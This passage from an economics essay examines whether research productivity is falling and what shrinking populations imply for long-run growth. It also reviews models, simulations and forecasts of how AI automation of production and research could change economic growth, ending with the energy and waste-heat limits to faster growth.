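This does not refute Bloom and colleagues, because they measure ideas by their effect on productivity growth, not by patents. R&D spending almost tripled over the period and firms obtained 1.5 times as many patents per dollar, so they must have obtained more than four times as many patents a year. Yet productivity growth did not rise. If it now takes about four times as many patents to raise productivity by 1 percent, ideas in Bloom and colleagues' sense have become harder to find, even though patents have not. The steady link between patents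 and sales is also compatible with this, because a firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to enlarge its stock by 10 percent, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more.

Fort and colleagues find that the total stock of US patents, and of breakthroughs, has been growing faster in percentage terms than it did in the 1970s, which is harder to reconcile with a shortage of ideas. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the loss must occur after invention. The researchers suggest that firms may now learn less from one another's inventions, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. But patents are an imperfect measure. Some inventions stay secret, and American courts and officials made software easier to patent during these decades, which would raise the number of patents per dollar without any change in what researchers discovered.

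Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets, citing research by Ryan Decker and colleagues in which the average firm's productivity kept growing as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Evidence from manufacturing fits this explanation less well. Lashkari and Pearce (2026) report in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* that growth in output per hour fell from about 3.5 percent a year in 1987 to 2007 to almost zero in 2010 to 2022. Productivity growth slowed at the largest firms as well as the rest, in both fast-growing and slow-growing industries. The most productive firms kept improving, but they were too small to affect the total much.

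### Rising returns and faster obsolescence

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, ask why managers would keep raising their research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Using census data on American manufacturers, they find that research has become more rewarding for the firms that do it. From 1977 to 1991, a 10 percent increase in R&D was associated with a rise of about 0.1 percent in a factory's productivity. From 2008 to 2018, the rise was almost 0.2 percent. If knowledge loses 15 percent of its value each year, the yearly return on R&D rose from 8.8 to 23.5 percent.

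A firm should keep investing until the return just covers its costs:

return on R&D = price of R&D × (real interest rate + obsolescence rate)

With a price of 1, an interest rate of 5 percent and knowledge that loses a tenth of its value each year, a firm needs a 15 percent return, or 30 percent if the knowledge loses a quarter of its value. Ando and colleagues find that neither the cost of research nor interest rates rose enough to explain the higher returns. They also rule out several obstacles to investment and conclude, by elimination, that knowledge must be going out of date faster. They find, too, that firms cut their own R&D more sharply than before when rivals increase theirs. In a later version of the paper, they argue that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of useful knowledge within firms, so that knowledge contributes less to growth.

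Obsolescence alone cannot explain slow growth in the whole economy. When a rival replaces a product with one that is 10 percent better, the old firm loses its investment, but customers still get the improvement. In Aghion and Howitt's model, if products became obsolete twice as often and growth stayed the same, the average gain from each replacement must have fallen from 10 percent to about 5 percent. That would mean smaller improvements, more duplicated work or more research aimed at taking a rival's customers. A firm can earn a high return from any of these while society gains little.

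The managers' behaviour could also have a simpler explanation in the growth of their markets. A 1 percent improvement is worth ten times as much to a company with $10 billion in sales as to one with $1 billion, so companies can sensibly pay more for it as their markets grow. Using data on listed companies and industries, Lashkari and Pearce reach the opposite conclusion about manufacturing. They estimate that R&D had a larger effect on productivity in 1987 to 2006 than over the whole period to 2022. Different samples may explain the disagreement, but it still makes the rise in returns less certain.

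The newer studies therefore suggest that the problem lies less in producing inventions than in turning them into growth. American firms still seem able to turn money into patents, and some of those patents into profits, but the country needs far more research than it once did for each percentage point of growth. If inventions spread too slowly, better competition policy might raise growth without more scientists. As the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, adding researchers is the obvious remedy only if low output per researcher is the main constraint.

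### Sources of growth that cannot keep rising

*Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. A country's economy can keep growing if its research effort grows fast enough, as the American effort did for eighty years. Whether research effort can keep growing that fast depends on where the extra research came from.

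Charles Jones has divided the growth of US output per person since the 1950s into its sources:

| Source | Contribution (percentage points a year) | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Better-educated workers | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives in school |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | Gains end once the barriers are gone |
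| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| A larger population | 0.3 | Lasts only while the population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

The third row includes the opening of skilled professions. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 but about 62 percent in 2010, because many talented women and Black men had entered jobs that had been closed to them. A country gains a great deal from ending such exclusion, but it can't repeat that gain.

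The fourth and fifth rows split the contribution of ideas using Jones's estimate that two-thirds of the growth in research came from the rising share of people doing it. Only the last 0.3 percentage points of growth could continue indefinitely, and only if the population kept growing by 1 percent a year. At 0.3 percent a year, living standards would take about 230 years to double, instead of 35.

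This somewhat resembles Gordon's argument, but Jones applies it to the causes of growth rather than to particular inventions. His version is also easier to check. Schooling has almost stopped rising, while the share of people in research is far below its limit. Roughly 1 percent of American workers are researchers. If that share rose by 2 percent a year, it would double in 35 years and reach 8 percent after about a century.

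Other countries have even more room to add researchers. By UNESCO's figures, India has fewer than 300 full-time researchers per million people, while the United States has well over 4,000. If India reached the American level, it would add about 6 million researchers to a world total of roughly 9 million in 2018. Growth from adding researchers must end eventually, but it could last for most of this century.

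The accounting also depends on the theory behind it. If each 1 percent improvement in technology made the next one only 0.2 percent harder, as with computer chips, population growth of 1 percent a year could support 5 percent annual growth from ideas. But that figure does not fit the national record, which is consistent with Jones's value of about 3 percent.

### What happens if the population shrinks

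Most growth theories assume a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asked what these theories imply if the population falls. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's scale. The same arithmetic applies to an exhaustible resource whose use falls by a constant percentage each year.

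A finite amount of research produces a finite amount of progress. Suppose that living standards rise in proportion to technology, that new ideas now raise them at a rate *g*, and that the number of researchers falls with the population at a rate η. With λ equal to 1, the equation for new ideas implies that living standards approach

today's level × [1 + (1 − φ) × *g*/η]^(1/(1 − φ))

When φ is exactly 1, as in Romer's theory, the limit is today's level times e^(*g*/η). The table shows these limits, with today's living standards set to 1 and growth from ideas starting at 1 percent a year. The conversion to birth rates is based on the assumptions that 2.1 births per woman keep a population constant and that a generation lasts 30 years.

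| Births per woman | Yearly fall in population | Limit, φ = 1 | Limit, φ = 0 | Limit, φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.55 | 1% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.15 | 2% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Even under Romer's assumption, which lets a constant population grow richer forever, a shrinking population leads to stagnation. Living standards level off without falling below today's, while the number of people keeps declining. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". Most of the slowdown would come early. With φ at −2 and the population falling by 1 percent a year, growth from ideas would drop from 1 percent to about 0.13 percent within a century.

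Jones also considered a version of the model in which parents choose how many children to have. They consider their own family's welfare but not the chance that a child will invent something that benefits everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies, so that both population and living standards keep growing. But if it waits too long, the population becomes so small relative to the stock of knowledge that even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

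### How likely a shrinking population is

In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected world population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly by 2100. It put the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent. Women worldwide were having about 2.25 children each, compared with about 5 in the 1960s, and more than half of all countries had fewer than 2.1 births per woman. The figure was about 1.6 for the United States and about 1 for China. South Korea's fell to 0.72 in 2023 and has since recovered a little. At 0.75 births per woman, each generation is about a third the size of the one before.

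The population could peak sooner than the UN projects, because the UN assumes that birth rates in the countries with the lowest fertility will recover somewhat. A 2020 projection by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation put the peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 and the population in 2100 at 8.8 billion. The number of researchers would probably peak later than the population, as long as poorer countries kept educating more scientists. *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* warns that it could become impossible to maintain current growth rates if the research population ages and shrinks. That warning already applies to some countries, but for the world as a whole it concerns the second half of the century more than the next decade.

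Jones's result holds only if fertility stays below replacement permanently, and nobody can know that it will. Groups that have many children, such as the Amish, will make up a growing share of the population if their children also have large families. Governments might also find policies that raise fertility more than those they have tried. However, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso report in *After the Spike* (2025) that they found no country where lifetime births per woman fell below 1.9 and later returned to replacement.

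Parents with fewer children can spend more on educating each of them. Holger Strulik showed in 2024 that growth can survive population decline if skills rise fast enough to offset it. Like Lucas's 1988 model, this requires skills to keep growing exponentially, and there is little evidence that they can.

A smaller population also leaves more land and minerals for each person. If natural resources have a weight of 0.05 in production, a 1 percent yearly fall in population adds 0.05 points to growth in output per person. Living standards would then never stop rising, but after a thousand years this effect would have made people only about 65 percent richer, while a population of 10 billion would have shrunk to fewer than half a million.

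Japan's population has been falling since about 2010, yet Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculate that its output per working-age adult rose by 32 percent between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than in the United States. Japan's slow growth therefore reflects ageing more than failing productivity. But Japanese firms can use ideas from a world whose population is still growing, so their success does not show what would happen if the world's population fell.

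The assumption most open to challenge is that research requires people. If machines could do enough of it, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of births.

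## Artificial intelligence and growth, 2017 to 2026

Higher output once led to more people and so to more ideas, until richer people began to have fewer children. Artificial intelligence (AI) could restore that feedback, because a growing economy can build more computers, and computers that do research would add to knowledge regardless of birth rates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research institute Epoch AI, give this as one reason AI might speed up growth about tenfold. They add that a workforce of AI systems could expand far faster than a human one, and that firms might automate much of the economy quickly.

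By Charles Jones's figures, technology improves about a third as fast as research grows, so research growing by 30 percent a year would improve technology by about 10 percent a year. But computers and electricity cost money, so research can keep growing that fast only if the economy does too.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out when such a feedback would sustain itself. Suppose machines have a weight α in producing goods and a weight *m* in producing ideas, people do the rest, and the population is constant. When technology improves by 1 percent, output rises, and people invest part of the gain until the economy has 1/(1 − α) percent more machines. Some of those machines do research. Each 1 percent increase in machines eventually improves technology by *m*/(1 − φ) percent, where φ measures how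 past discoveries affect new ones. Multiplying the two steps gives the further improvement that follows from each 1 percent improvement:

q = *m* / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)]

If q is below one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and growth fades. If q is one, growth is steady. If q is above one, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite in a finite time, which economists call a singularity.

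| Machines' weight in production | Machines' weight in research | φ | q | Growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Fades |
| 1/3 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | Fades |
| 2/3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Steady |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Explosive |
| 1 | Above 0 | Below 1 | No limit | Explosive |

Fully automated research can keep growth going by itself if φ is zero, but not if φ is −2, the value Jones's figures suggest. At −2, the economy runs short of workers to make things, so it can't build enough machines to keep up with the rising difficulty of discovery.

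Machines could also take over all production without doing any research. Output would then be proportional to capital, so adding machines would never run into diminishing returns. If technology stays the same, such an economy grows at a constant rate as long as people save enough. If technology improves at a constant rate, the growth rate rises forever, though output never becomes infinite.

The formula for q assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and people. With an elasticity below one, machines' share of income falls as they become plentiful, and only further automation can raise it again. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then be steady even while machines take over more tasks. If firms automate a share θ of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person eventually grows at θ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automating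 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year with σ at 0.5 gives 2 percent growth. This would explain how the growth rate could stay the same through 150 years of automation. In their words, growth may be limited "by what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, also found that the answer depends mainly on how well information can replace other inputs. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation. The number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant, because capital's share of income gradually rises.

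Capital takes over from labour slowly. With an elasticity of substitution between them of 1.25, a tenfold increase in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only 58 percent. An economy could therefore be heading for a singularity for decades before this was obvious from its growth rate, so Nordhaus looked for earlier signs: productivity growth speeding up, capital's share of income rising towards 100 percent, and the prices of capital goods falling faster and faster.

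Hanson says that four of the six predictions failed. Futurism reports that in an earlier version of the paper, the economy met two of seven predictions, and Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary, says the tests indicate that the singularity will come no earlier than 2100.

These results are good evidence that computers had not set off a growth explosion by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do most human work, because the tests extend trends from an economy in which computers did a limited set of tasks. The elasticity could change if AI learned to do the rest.

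### Weak links

A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and economists use the same term for an essential task that limits output however productive the other tasks become. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP, and AI makes its output unlimited while everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ − 1))

as long as σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent.

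| Share of GDP made unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33 percent (roughly half of all paid work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, unlimited output of any task would make total output infinite. If it is below one, the tasks whose output is still limited would cap total output, as a fixed supply of energy would.

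The formula leaves out the gain from moving workers and machines to other tasks. If AI writes all the software, for example, programmers can do other work. If the people and machines released from the automated tasks were equally useful in the remaining ones, output would instead be multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(1/(σ − 1)). Automating a third of GDP with σ at 0.3 would then raise output by 78 percent rather than 19 percent. The true figure probably lies between the two, because programmers cannot quickly retrain as, say, nurses. Even the larger gain is finite and happens only once.

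Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is below one. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet income from computers fell from about 4.3 percent of US business output around 2000 to 3 percent recently. Computing became so cheap that its share fell despite the increase in quantity. If computing power had been a good substitute for everything else, its share would have risen.

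### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use this framework to ask how much past growth came from automation. No statistical office records the share of tasks that machines perform, so they had ChatGPT list about a hundred essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle perform, and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

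With σ at 0.3, the formula for steady automation converts 1.7 percent a year into growth of 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent. The technology that multiplies workers' output grew at almost exactly that rate. People therefore seem to have improved very little at the tasks they still performed, apart from the effect of education, which is counted separately in the data. For example, a graduate today probably writes essays without a computer about as well as a graduate did in 1950.

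Jones and Tonetti also calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had improved as fast as they did but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Better machines for one task, such as threshing, add little to output when the economy is short of workers for another, such as typing.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, automation would explain only about half of the growth in workers' productivity, and the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. A lower elasticity matters less, since with σ at 0.1 the lost growth would still be at least 57 percent. The method also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. This assumption is plausible because machines are often good at what people find hard, but nobody has tested it directly.

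### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth with a model in which research depends on output, so automation leads to more ideas, and more ideas make further automation worthwhile. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate measured for American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

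Jones presented the newest results, from two simulations, in a talk in May 2026. If the historical pattern continues, growth rises slowly and reaches 3 percent only towards the end of the century, and people in 2060 are only 15 percent richer than they would be at a constant 2 percent. If all machines improve like computers, growth reaches about 7 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. But the second simulation starts with growth at 4.7 percent in 2020, which did not happen, so it is better evidence of how long an acceleration could take than of when one would occur.

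What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. In the version based on past patterns, there are three possibilities:

| Tasks left to people | Eventual growth |
|---|---|
| 3 percent of tasks forever | Falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Rises to about 19 percent a year |
| None after some date | Explodes |

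For about 75 years, growth speeds up and looks the same on all three paths, so people living then could not tell from the growth rate whether it would explode or fade. World3's scenarios have the same weakness.

The middle row still relies on births. Its 19 percent comes from a formula much like the one in Jones's earlier theory:

long-run growth = Φ*n* / (1 − Φ)

Here *n* is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 percent a year, and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between ideas, machines and output, much as q did. They estimate Φ at 0.95 from the history of American business, which implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year. A Φ of 0.90 would imply 9 percent, so the exact growth figure means little. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero in both cases. With the computer industry's figures, Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even without any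 increase in population. Whether AI can sustain growth without a growing population therefore depends on whether it pushes Φ past one. Past automation appears to have left the economy just below that point.

### Critics who expect faster automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in this model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines equally at all tasks, whereas firms have good reason to direct research at the tasks that slow production. The model also has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so AI that improves AI cannot accelerate ahead of other technology. And it assumes that only people supply labour, although companies can now build digital workers.

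Firms have always had a reason to automate the tasks that hold them back, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects the results. Coey's objection is strongest if AI makes those tasks much easier to automate. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that it does, because older machines each did a particular job, while recent AI systems apply what they learn from one task to others. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The blog forecasts robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

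Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for several decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at any of these jobs that growth requires, but nobody has shown that yet. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which succeeded in a desert race in 2005 and is still in limited use more than twenty years later. This is one case from before AI systems became general, but it shows how long it can take for people to rely on a machine after it works in a demonstration.

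Some models with bottlenecks still produce very fast growth. In a simulation by Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent. Much of the difference between these results and the small gains from weak links comes from the speed of automation. In the more generous weak-link formula, in which freed workers move to other tasks, automating 30 percent of the economy doubles output if σ is 0.5. That adds about 2.4 percentage points a year to growth if it takes thirty years, and about 15 if it takes five. In both cases, growth would fall back afterwards unless AI automated more tasks.

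### Forecasts for the next few years

Most short-run forecasts multiply the share of tasks AI affects by the gain on each. Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got about 0.7 points. When they instead assumed AI would resemble earlier technological revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that the disagreement comes from the inputs, not the method.

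Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, vary those inputs openly. Their model covers the United States to 2030 and lets AI do cognitive work but not physical work:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks done with AI in 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
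| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.2% | +0.6% |

The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Korinek and Charles Jones wrote it at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects. Jones joined the company as a paid employee on 30 June 2026, according to a note on the Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). In the essay, he says growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

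The figures in the last row of the table are surprisingly small for a technology that might automate discovery. The model sets the research budget at a fixed share of GDP, so a 32 percent larger economy does 32 percent more research. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but research takes decades to have its full effect. The model also does not let new ideas improve AI. If AI systems speed up their own development, that speedup has to be included in the assumed gains on each task, so the model cannot produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues say their innovation figures are probably a lower bound. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one of their reviewers thought they might be underestimating AI's effect on technological progress, while others considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment.

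The heads of AI companies and their staff often expect growth about as fast as in the extreme scenario, or faster. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it could reach 30 percent or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to allow for the economy doubling during the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

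The economists Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly but consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then choosing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time requires annual growth of 4.7 percent, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent.

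Some argue that double-digit economic growth requires several conditions at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and automated research has to make technology improve explosively. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make instead of on personal services or scarce land. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it. AI must also not enable cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.

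The condition about research may be too strict for a short burst of growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent with almost no help from faster research, because AI takes over a large amount of existing work within four years. But that growth can last only while there is more work to take over, so sustaining double-digit growth for decades would also require faster research.

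Moll has bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. A win would be evidence against the most extreme forecasts, but it would not show whether growth can reach 10 percent.

### What AI has done to productivity so far

Output per hour at US businesses outside farming grew by about 2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to 2025, compared with about 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to official data. AI can explain little of this faster growth, which followed a long slowdown. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. AI's effect on productivity in the whole economy still appeared small in mid-2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Bank of America estimates the current effect at 0.1 percent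 and expects the eventual gain to be ten times as large, according to Fortune (2026).

Even these estimates are less precise than they look. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the vast spending on data centres, but can also understate AI's wider benefits. For example, firms often record the cost of training a model as a running expense rather than an investment.

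A small effect in 2026 is consistent with every scenario in the table above, because Korinek and colleagues start them all from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and the scenarios barely differ until after 2027. The figures show no growth explosion yet. They also show that AI can have impressive abilities for some time without much effect on output.

### What AI has done to research so far

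Some inventions raise output once and then stop adding to growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Once every home had electric light, productivity remained higher, but the light bulb no longer increased it. The paper contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, which made a long series of other inventions possible, and the microscope, which improved research itself. For growth over centuries, it matters most whether AI improves research as the microscope did.

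There is already good evidence that AI is speeding up research, at least in some fields. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools are accelerating research and development, and point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to the use of AI coding tools in AI research. AI has also begun to solve major open problems in mathematics. In 2026, OpenAI's AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

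A theory in which only people can make discoveries is therefore out of date. In Jones's example of a weak link, a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI can now do much of the hard thinking needed to answer a question, though in the Navier–Stokes case people had chosen the question long before.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it step by step. A new drug has to pass trials that take years, and a new alloy has to hold up in use. Suppose mathematical reasoning makes up 5 percent of research costs and AI supplies it without limit. Under the weak-link formula, with σ at 0.5 and φ at −2, research output rises by about 5 percent and technology ends up less than 2 percent better. If AI could do half of all research without limit, research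 output would double and technology would eventually be 26 percent better. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to keep taking over more of the experiments, trials and construction.

These estimates may be too low if abundant good theory reduces the number of experiments scientists need, as AlphaFold has done for some protein structures. They also treat research as a fixed list of tasks, but AI might make discoveries in ways unlike the old ones. The mathematical results cannot yet show whether either effect is large enough to raise productivity across the economy. The best place to look for these effects would be fields with slow physical tests, such as drug development, where research productivity has been falling for decades.

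### Whether faster growth brings the physical limits closer

If AI does speed up growth, the physical limits stay where they are and the economy reaches them sooner. The table applies the waste-heat calculations for the Earth to faster growth in energy use, starting from today's level:

| Growth in energy use per year | Years until waste heat warms the Earth by 6°C | Years until its surface reaches the boiling point of water |
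|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 280 | 420 |
| 5% | 130 | 200 |
| 10% | 67 | 100 |
| 30% | 24 | 36 |

At 10 percent growth, waste heat would become a problem within the lifetimes of children born today, rather than for distant descendants as at 2.3 percent. The economy would reach the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy in about 1,700 years at 10 percent growth, compared with about 8,200 years at 2 percent. The models that predict infinite output in 2060 leave out energy and materials, whose limits make that outcome impossible.

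AI might help GDP grow faster than energy use by designing more efficient machines or creating valuable services that need little power. But the faster the economy grows, the sooner growth offsets each improvement. If technology cut the energy needed per unit of output by 90 percent, energy use would return to its old level in a century at 2.3 percent growth, 24 years at 10 percent and 9 years at 30 percent. To postpone the limits on energy use, AI would have to improve efficiency as quickly as it expands output.

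Energy supply could slow an AI boom long before waste heat did. Once machines can do the work, labour is no longer the main constraint on growth, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to become the constraint instead. An economy growing by 16.6 percent a year would be ten times as large within 15 years. That is the most a fixed supply of energy allows if energy starts at 10 percent of spending and the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is 0.5. The economy would have to build power stations and mines, or find ways to do without them, nearly as fast as it grew. Automated construction might make that possible for a while, but the Earth's capacity to shed heat would become the constraint within a few decades, and further growth in energy use would then have to take place in space.
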